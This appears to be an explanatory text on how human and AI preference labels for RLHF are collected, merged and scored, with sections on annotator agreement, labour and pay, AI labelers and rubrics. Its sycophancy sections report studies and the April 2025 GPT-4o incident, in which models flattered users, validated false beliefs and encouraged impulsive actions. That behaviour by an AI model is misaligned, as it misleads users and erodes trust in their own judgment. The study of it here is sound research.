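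Another way to check annotators' judgments is to have several people judge the same pair and measure how often they agree. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right check depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the developers, the developers' own answers are the natural standard. If they are supposed to represent a population with varied views, disagreement isn't an error, and removing people who disagree makes the group less representative.

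Agreement rates also need a correction for luck. Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that removes this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If both annotators choose the first response half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, so the 72.6% agreement of Ouyang and colleagues corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% of Bai and colleagues to about 0.26.

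The correction matters even more when one answer is very common. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of responses as safe. They would agree by chance on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

On a graded scale, plain kappa treats "better" against "much better" as just as bad a disagreement as "much better" against "much worse". Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more heavily. The quadratic version uses squared differences:

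$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' answers to the same task, and $D_e$ is the average expected by chance. On a scale from −3 to 3, answers of −3 and +3 have a squared difference of 36, while answers of −1 and +1 have a squared difference of 4. Answers of +1 and +3 also have a squared difference of 4, although both annotators chose the same winner. Weighted kappa therefore mixes agreement about the winner with agreement about the size of the win, and it can't be compared directly with a simple agreement rate.

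### A full example: HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a public dataset of 40,476 samples, also from NVIDIA. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and two models from a pool of 17 answered each one. General questions make up 46% of the samples, code 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science, technology, engineering and mathematics 12%.

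More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied those for the English-language data, and Translated, a translation company, supplied those for the other languages. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience in software engineering for the code, and fluency for the other languages. Three to five people judged each sample independently, following these steps:

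1. Decide whether the task is suitable. Annotators skipped tasks that contained private information, asked for medical or legal advice, or needed abilities the models lacked, such as internet access.
2. Rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explain the helpfulness rating in 2 to 10 sentences.
3. Choose a preference from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, but annotators could answer that neither response was valid.
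4. Give a reason for the preference in 10 to 50 words.

HelpSteer2-Preference had already left zero off the scale to stop annotators from choosing a neutral score and make them look for small differences. Under the newer dataset's guidelines, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter response when two seem equally good, so some of the weakest preferences reflect only a difference in length.

The guidelines also rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, with length and complexity normally used only as tiebreakers. Annotators should weigh how serious the errors are instead of counting them. In one example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England but gets the date and city right. The strength of the preference should also match the helpfulness ratings,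 so "much better" requires a gap of at least two points.

Annotators could check facts with a search engine but were not allowed to use language models, and both suppliers took steps to prevent it. Otherwise, a dataset of human preferences could partly record a chatbot's preferences. Not every project bans language models. The guidelines for human annotators behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another preference-data project, include passages on using them as well as web search.

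### Merging several answers into one label

Wang, Zeng and colleagues first removed every sample if any annotator had said that neither response was valid. For each remaining sample, they kept the three answers closest to each other, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number.

If five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the three closest answers are −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the final label is that Response 1 is better. The two annotators who preferred Response 2, one of them strongly, have no effect on the label. Averaging all five answers would give −0.2, which rounds to 0, a tie. A simple majority vote would favor Response 1 by three to two, but would not record how strongly the annotators preferred it.

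If even the three closest answers span more than two points, the team discards the sample. For example, with answers of −3, −1, +2 and +3, the closest three are −1, +2 and +3, which span four points. The team takes such a spread as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Rounding can still produce ties. The answers −1, −1 and +1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, although two of the three annotators preferred Response 1. The team kept ties in the published dataset but left them out when training reward models.

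The team calculated a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the resulting dataset after removing the outlying answers and the samples with large disagreements, and they credit these steps for part of the high agreement. Such filtering can have a large effect. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which used the same rule, the raw answers had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest answers and dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping ties, which were 22% of the remaining tasks, raised it to 0.878.

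After filtering, the three answers to a sample lie within two points of each other, so their average squared difference is at most about 2.7. The final labels in HelpSteer3-Preference have a standard deviation of 1.95, so the squared difference between the labels of two random samples averages about 7.6. By this rough calculation, kappa would be about 0.65 even if every sample had the most disagreement the filter allows. A kappa of 0.890 therefore shows that the remaining answers are consistent, but not how often people agreed before filtering.

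The two suppliers' grades also differed. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose −2 or +2, while Translated's grades cluster around 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to give firmer judgments, or that the prompts in other languages were easier and the responses more alike. If the first explanation is right, "better" from Scale AI may mean the same as "slightly better" from Translated.

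The written reasons give some idea of what people were judging. About half contain words related to correctness, about half contain words related to clarity, and 31% mention length or detail. These shares are probably underestimates, since the team searched only for a fixed list of common words.

### Who does the work, and what it costs

Annotators work in many countries, but the mix depends on the task. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 57% of the annotators for general questions were in the United States and 17% were in Britain. For code, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and Translated pays its annotators at least their local minimum wage.

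Developers increasingly want specialists to compare responses, because a person without training in a field can't reliably tell which of two expert-sounding answers is right. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although these companies had the strongest models and could have used those models to label responses instead.

Specialists can cost many times as much as general workers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* paid people with at least some college education $12 an hour, the rate recommended by the recruiting platform Prolific. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

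The highest pay rates are unusual. On December 4, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs, which publishes *The AI Training Rate Card*, listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, platforms' rates ranged from 24 dollars an hour at Volga Partners to 300 dollars an hour at Surge AI. These advertised rates cover all kinds of AI training work, including tasks other than comparing responses, and don't show how many hours people get.

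A preference pair can cost from cents to hundreds of dollars. A worker who earns 12 dollars an hour and judges 90 pairs an hour costs about 13 cents a pair. A lawyer who earns 400 dollars an hour and takes ten minutes to compare two answers and write a reason costs about 67 dollars a pair. HelpSteer3-Preference has at least three people judge each pair, which would cost 200 dollars with three such lawyers.

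Many of the people who do the better-paid work have lost other jobs or can't find enough work in their own field. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a second job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes workers at Mercor, a company that finds professionals to produce training data. Mercor puts their number at about 30,000 a week. One worker, given the pseudonym Katya, had lost her content marketing work to AI. She followed an advertisement for writing jobs from 45 dollars an hour to Mercor's page, but closed it because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she was invited to apply and did. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later announced that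 it was canceled.

Her next project was rating conversations between users and a chatbot, for qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. The canceled project had been a newer kind of work, in which several hundred people wrote prompts that a user might send, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. According to 凤凰网, the change from ratings to criteria came about because ratings had produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but weren't reliable enough to be useful. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write such criteria, so that work without a single correct answer, such as a financial analysis, can be scored more like a test.

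## What human labels measure, and why people disagree

When annotators disagree about a pair, developers usually take the majority's answer or, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, discard the pair if the answers are too far apart. Either way, they treat disagreement as error. Some disagreement does come from error, as when annotators press the wrong key, skim long responses, read vague instructions differently, or miss a mistake because they don't know the subject. But two careful, well-informed people can also want different things from an answer, and an annotator with no opinion about a pair may pick a response only because the task requires one.

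*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation. Slips are mostly random, so they tend to cancel out when several people judge the same pair. But if most annotators lack the knowledge to spot an error, a larger group will just repeat the wrong answer. And if people's values differ, the average may be a position none of them holds. It's impossible to tell from a single vote whether it reflects a slip, a lack of knowledge or the annotator's values.

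### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined each annotator's separate answers in two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They called a pair diverging if annotators picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred the first response and at least one strongly preferred the second.

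The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. The table gives the most common causes found in both datasets, as percentages of diverging pairs.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting | 20 | 32 |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
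| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is wrong. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths, while the other printed a command line for the user to type into.

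Errors account for a minority of these disagreements. The shares are uncertain because the researchers inferred annotators' reasons from the text and agreed only moderately with each other on how to classify them (a kappa of about 0.6). They may also have overlooked some errors that the annotators missed. Still, the results are evidence against the usual assumption that dissenting votes are mostly noise.

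### Answers without a settled opinion

Researchers who study opinion surveys have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing often happens when people label responses. They place labels on a spectrum:

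- A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it, so it contains no information about the person's values.
- A constructed preference is a judgment that the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It contains some information but may change with the wording or the setting.
- A genuine preference is stable, though some are more settled than others.

They add a fourth category, the measurement artifact, for answers that result from confusion or a badly designed task.

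They propose telling these apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, swapping the order of the responses, and comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. None of these tests detects when two annotators consistently interpret "helpful" differently, for example one as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive".

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. In one case, the prompt was "Hello", the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the annotator scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

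The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. About 17% of the time, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points.

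Those last two figures overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, and dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. For the verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the two counts added together (28 of 150), although nobody would apply both filters. They also chose mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, and removing a random half of the annotators would flip some verdicts too.

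The measure of inconsistency can also mistake real distinctions for inconsistency. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who rates everything on a dangerous theme as harmful therefore looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a safety question from a request for instructions. This alone could explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. Most annotators also varied less within themes than across random prompts, which suggests their judgments had some structure.

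The evidence from PRISM is thin. PRISM counted 136 pairs of scores as inconsistent, but the responses were identical in only 65 of them, and a person can reasonably score two different replies differently. It also classified cases as non-attitudes partly by whether anyone could have a real preference about such content, so an unstable score for a greeting was almost certain to be put in that category. In the harm data, one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent. One of the three pairs judged equivalent contains two different questions: which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives, and where the bank's chief executive went to college.

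So some people's scores are unstable, especially when the content gives them little to judge. Neither test repeated a choice between two responses, so how often those choices change is still unknown. A person could score two responses 60 and 40 one day and 85 and 70 the next, and prefer the same one both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering annotators improves the reward model.

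### Three roles for an annotator

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne describes three possible ones. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. In the evidence role, they tell the designers facts or community opinions that the designers don't know. In the authority role, they have some right to decide the matter because they represent the people the model will affect.

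| Role | Whom to recruit | How to handle disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Treat it as error; the designers can overrule anyone |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Treat it mostly as error; a majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the share of votes, because the division is part of the finding |
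| Authority | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair procedure, which may be majority rule |

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer a response that quotes a song lyric in full, including an offensive word, and three prefer one that leaves the word out. Designers who want their own policy applied can side with the three. If they want to know what the community finds acceptable, the answer is 70%, and recording only that the first response won discards that information. If the annotators have the authority to decide, a vote may settle the matter, though a minority that loses every vote has grounds for complaint. If the question were instead about a drug dose and the three were pharmacists, the designers should listen to them.

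Mixing annotators' roles can defeat the purpose of recruiting them. For example, if a developer recruits a representative sample and then removes people for disagreeing with the staff, the sample may no longer be representative. Coyne also criticizes instructions like Ouyang and colleagues' request that annotators make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because they don't tell annotators whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne suggests that this confusion explains some of the low agreement between annotators, which is plausible but untested.

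Coyne advises splitting the task and choosing a role for each part. Knowledgeable people would judge accuracy, a sample of the community would judge offensiveness, the company would set the style, and a representative body would decide how the model handles political controversies. Someone still has to weigh the parts when they conflict, as with any set of separate labels. Coyne replies that a single overall label also contains such a weighting, but the weighting is hidden.

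### Do people reward agreement and polish?

Annotators can also agree and all be wrong in the same direction. The best-studied example is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, though people also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

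In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they paired a persuasive reply that endorsed it with a reply that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Annotators usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and the false beliefs were someone else's, so their mistakes show how hard it is to recognize a persuasive falsehood rather than how much people enjoy flattery.

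Presentation strongly affected the scores given by the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human labels. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time, but usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that voters may also favor confident, long or emoji-filled answers, but it doesn't measure the effect.

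Most early studies of sycophancy didn't separate agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, which isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claims were valid and to rate each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. They applied this to three datasets: HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' data; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment. The figures are percentages of pairs.

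| Compared with the rejected response, the preferred one was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6 | 51.8 | 69.8 |
| Less agreeable | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |

People lean weakly toward agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this lean appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. The worst result came from Chatbot Arena, where the more agreeable response won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one when users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. The same gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

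Two other studies also found a limited bias toward sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for personal advice in preference datasets. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers made responses more sycophantic. People preferred the altered version only about half the time, while language models prompted to act as judges chose it far more often.

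The bias seems stronger when people are judging advice about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the sycophantic model trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports a 9% difference in rated quality. Each participant talked to only one of the two models, so the 9% doesn't measure how often people would choose the sycophantic reply in a direct comparison.

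This difference may help explain the Chatbot Arena result, because its voters often ask on their own behalf, whereas HH-RLHF's workers played the part of a user. The difference also suggests that feedback from ordinary users needs more careful handling than labels from paid annotators.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

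The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up rates a single response, so it isn't a preference pair. It comes only from users who choose to click, and it can mean that the answer was correct or merely pleasant. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much harm this signal did, because the update combined several changes, including some to memory, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

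OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. It also did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Afterward, the company added tests for sycophancy and said it would let behavior problems block a release even when user trials looked good.

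### Remedies and their limits

Hiring more annotators helps correct occasional mistakes. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if most people believe a persuasive falsehood, so that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's judgments to reduce sycophancy, but this works only when most people can already recognize the sycophantic answer.

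Experts are the better choice for judging such claims, but their opinions on matters of taste deserve no extra weight. Letting ordinary annotators look things up costs less than hiring experts, but Sharma and colleagues didn't allow their annotators to do so.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each annotator some items twice, which catches people who answer at random. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers could also let annotators say they have no preference. A forced choice, as on NVIDIA's scale without a zero, makes people pick a response even when they see no difference.

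When disagreement is real, a developer can use the share of votes as the label. If six of ten people prefer response A, a soft label of 0.6 trains a Bradley-Terry reward model to score A about 0.4 higher than B. A majority label records only that A won, which pushes the scores further apart. With few annotators, the vote share is a rough estimate. If 60% of a population prefers A, the share in a sample of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

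Training a reward model on every annotator's answer doesn't by itself make its scores reflect disagreement. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when trained on majority labels, and 0.67 when trained on every annotator's answer. But the second model still favored one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each response were better at distinguishing disagreement from agreement. Even then, the policy has to give one reply, and an estimate that 40% of people would dislike it doesn't determine what the reply should be.

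Keeping separate labels for different groups would let a developer decide whose preferences count for which purpose. Coyne discusses jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose the mix of people whose predicted votes decide the label. In Li and colleagues' harm ratings, people's demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Choosing the groups is therefore hard, because most disagreement would remain inside any group defined by such traits.

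Li and colleagues predicted harm ratings better by fitting models to individuals. But a model given one person's views can also flatter that person more effectively. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, the rate of inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by 7 percentage points.

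## How AI labelers compare and score responses

An AI labeler takes a prompt and one or more responses and returns a choice between two responses, a set of ratings, a single score, or a mark for each written criterion. A developer can then turn this output into a label. The format matters because the same model can rate two responses as equal when asked for one overall score, but far apart when asked about specific requirements.

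### Choosing between two responses under a written principle

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic produced its labels for harmlessness:

1. The model that will later be trained writes two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behavior.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful response, which "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say."
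3. The program builds a multiple-choice question from the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The question ends with the unfinished sentence "The answer is:", and a few solved examples come before it.
4. A second language model, the feedback model, computes how likely it is to continue with (A) and with (B).
5. The program rescales these two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The result is a soft label.

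Anthropic made 182,831 labels this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one preference model on both.

Drawing a new principle for each pair gave a noticeably more robust preference model than using one principle throughout, though the team judged this by inspection and reported no figures. The principles were also easy to change. When policies trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies, the team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, which seemed to help. With human labels, this correction would have required new instructions and a new round of labeling.

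### Working out a soft label

Language models usually give probabilities as natural logarithms. Suppose the log-probability is −0.4 for the first response and −1.6 for the second. The soft label for the first response is

$$\frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{-0.4} + e^{-1.6}} = \frac{0.67}{0.67 + 0.20} = 0.77$$

The two original probabilities add up to 0.87 because the model might also have continued with some other token, and the rescaling leaves out that remainder. The calculation has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so a reward model trained on this label learns to score the first response 1.2 points higher, which is the difference between the two log-probabilities.

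An AI labeler's preference can depend on the order in which it sees the two responses. Lee and colleagues found this bias in their labelers, especially the smaller ones, so they had the labeler judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. For example, a response that receives 0.77 when shown first and 0.55 when shown second gets a final label of 0.66.

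Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the results doubles the number of calls to the labeler, but it cancels a steady preference for one position. A labeler that always gives 0.77 to the first response would give the same response 0.77 when it comes first and 0.23 when it comes second. The average is 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference between the responses themselves.

Some pipelines have the judge pick a winner without using probabilities or swapping the order of the responses. In a template in NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, one model writes response A at temperature 0.9 and response B at temperature 0.3. The same model then judges them and returns "A" or "B", and a program saves the winner as "chosen" and the loser as "rejected".

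NVIDIA's template is easy to run, but the judge compares each pair only once, and the response generated at the higher temperature always comes first, as response A. If the judge favors whichever response comes first, the pairs will train the policy to write more like its high-temperature samples. The judge also runs at temperature 0.9, so when it is nearly undecided its verdict is close to random, and the saved label doesn't show that. The template makes 100 pairs by default and is a starting point for other developers, not a description of how NVIDIA trains its own models.

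### Reasoning before the answer

Anthropic also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This significantly improved the larger models' choices on a test of 438 comparisons. However, the reasoning usually ends by naming a winner. The model then gives that option a probability close to 1, mostly because it has just written that conclusion, so the probability no longer shows how close the decision was.

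To correct this, the team clamped the labels, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% trains the reward model toward a score difference of 4.6, while a label of 60% trains it toward a difference of only 0.4, which helps explain why clamping has such a large effect.

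Clamping doesn't restore the lost information about confidence, because nearly every raw label was close to 0 or 1, so nearly every clamped label must have been 0.4 or 0.6. Sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the results gives a more informative label. If four of five samples give A a probability near 1 and the fifth gives it a probability near 0, the average is about 0.8. Averaging five samples improved accuracy a little further on Anthropic's 438 comparisons, but it takes five times as much generated text. When the feedback model answered without reasoning, its soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and training on them worked much better than training on labels of exactly 0 or 1.

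Lee and colleagues called the labeler twice for each judgment. They first asked it to explain which response was better. They then repeated the original prompt with the explanation added and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". Asking for an explanation first consistently brought the labels closer to people's choices, while detailed instructions and solved examples helped only on some tasks.

### Rating each response on several aspects

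A labeler can also rate each response on a scale. Lee and colleagues asked a model for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. Fractional scores make ties rarer, which is useful when a developer turns ratings into pairs. Lee and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards instead of making pairs.

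Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the best-known dataset of AI ratings, *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including real ChatGPT conversations and questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models like Pythia-12B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. They also gave each model a randomly chosen instruction about how to behave, which made the responses more varied.

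GPT-4 then rated about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction following
- truthfulness
- honesty, which here means expressing as much uncertainty as the response's accuracy warrants
- helpfulness

The grading instructions described what each score from 1 to 5 meant for each aspect. GPT-4 rated all four responses to a prompt in one call, so that it would apply the same standard to each, and wrote a reason for every score.

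The four ratings are averaged into one score per response, and the response with the higher score is preferred. The average weights every aspect equally, so a response can win despite making false statements. For example, a response rated 5 for instruction following, honesty and helpfulness but 2 for truthfulness averages 4.25, which beats a response rated 4 on everything. A developer who considers truthfulness essential has to give it more weight or reject responses that score low on it.

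Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score. They trained one reward model on the averaged aspect ratings and another on the overall scores. The first agreed with human choices on 71.0% of pairs across four datasets, and the second on 69.9%. Most of that gap came from one dataset, where the rates were 65.2% and 62.0%. Scoring by aspect may not be the cause, because GPT-4 rated the aspects of all four responses together but gave overall scores one response at a time.

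### Reward models as labelers

A reward model can also label new pairs, as in iterative DPO, by picking the response with the higher score. The sigmoid of the score difference can serve as a soft label. A standard reward model takes little compute to run because it generates no text, and the order of the responses doesn't affect their scores because it scores each one separately. But it learned to score responses from earlier pairs, so any spurious feature favored in those pairs can carry over into the new labels.

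The scores also come without reasons. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the task was to write a sentence containing the word "dense". Two responses each described a dense forest in a correct sentence, but the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored one 33.1 and the other 8.0.

Generative reward models write a critique before they score. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), this makes their judgments easier to interpret but more variable from run to run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that standard reward models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

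*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a small open model, describes a generative reward model. To make it, NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, human votes from Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety data. Given a conversation and two responses, the reward model reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

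NVIDIA trained the model by reinforcement learning, subtracting one point of reward for each point by which its scores and ranking were off. If the correct scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the model answers 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, its second score and its ranking are each off by one, so the reward is −2. An answer in the wrong format lowers the reward by another 10 points. The reward doesn't depend on the critique, so the model can earn a perfect reward even if its critique gives bad reasons for the right numbers. The training data included every pair in both orders to prevent position bias.

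When NVIDIA used this reward model to train Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy generated 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with the next, which took 16. Each response was shown first in one comparison and second in another, and its reward was based on the average of its two scores.

The program uses the ranking only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. It then subtracts the ranking from 3.5, adds the result to the first response's score and subtracts it from the second's. If both responses score 4 and the ranking is 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5. These tied responses end up 3 points apart, which is more than the 2 points between responses that scored 5 and 3.

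### Rubrics written for each prompt

All the methods so far apply the same standards to every prompt. A rubric, or checklist, instead states what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. A judge scores each item separately, and a program adds up the scores.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer to each question as a guide. Every item belongs to one of four categories: essential, important, optional, or pitfall, which is a mistake to avoid. The score of a response is

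$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. The experiments used weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. It also asks about the role of solubility products, constants that describe how much of an ionic compound dissolves, although boric acid isn't ionic. The table applies the rubric to two imagined responses.

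| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains this by polarity | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses the role of solubility products | 0.7 | No | No |
| Explains the effect of emulsifiers, with an example | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Analyzes the properties of the acid and the solvents | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | 0.9 | Yes | No |
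| Adds examples or further detail | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Total | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

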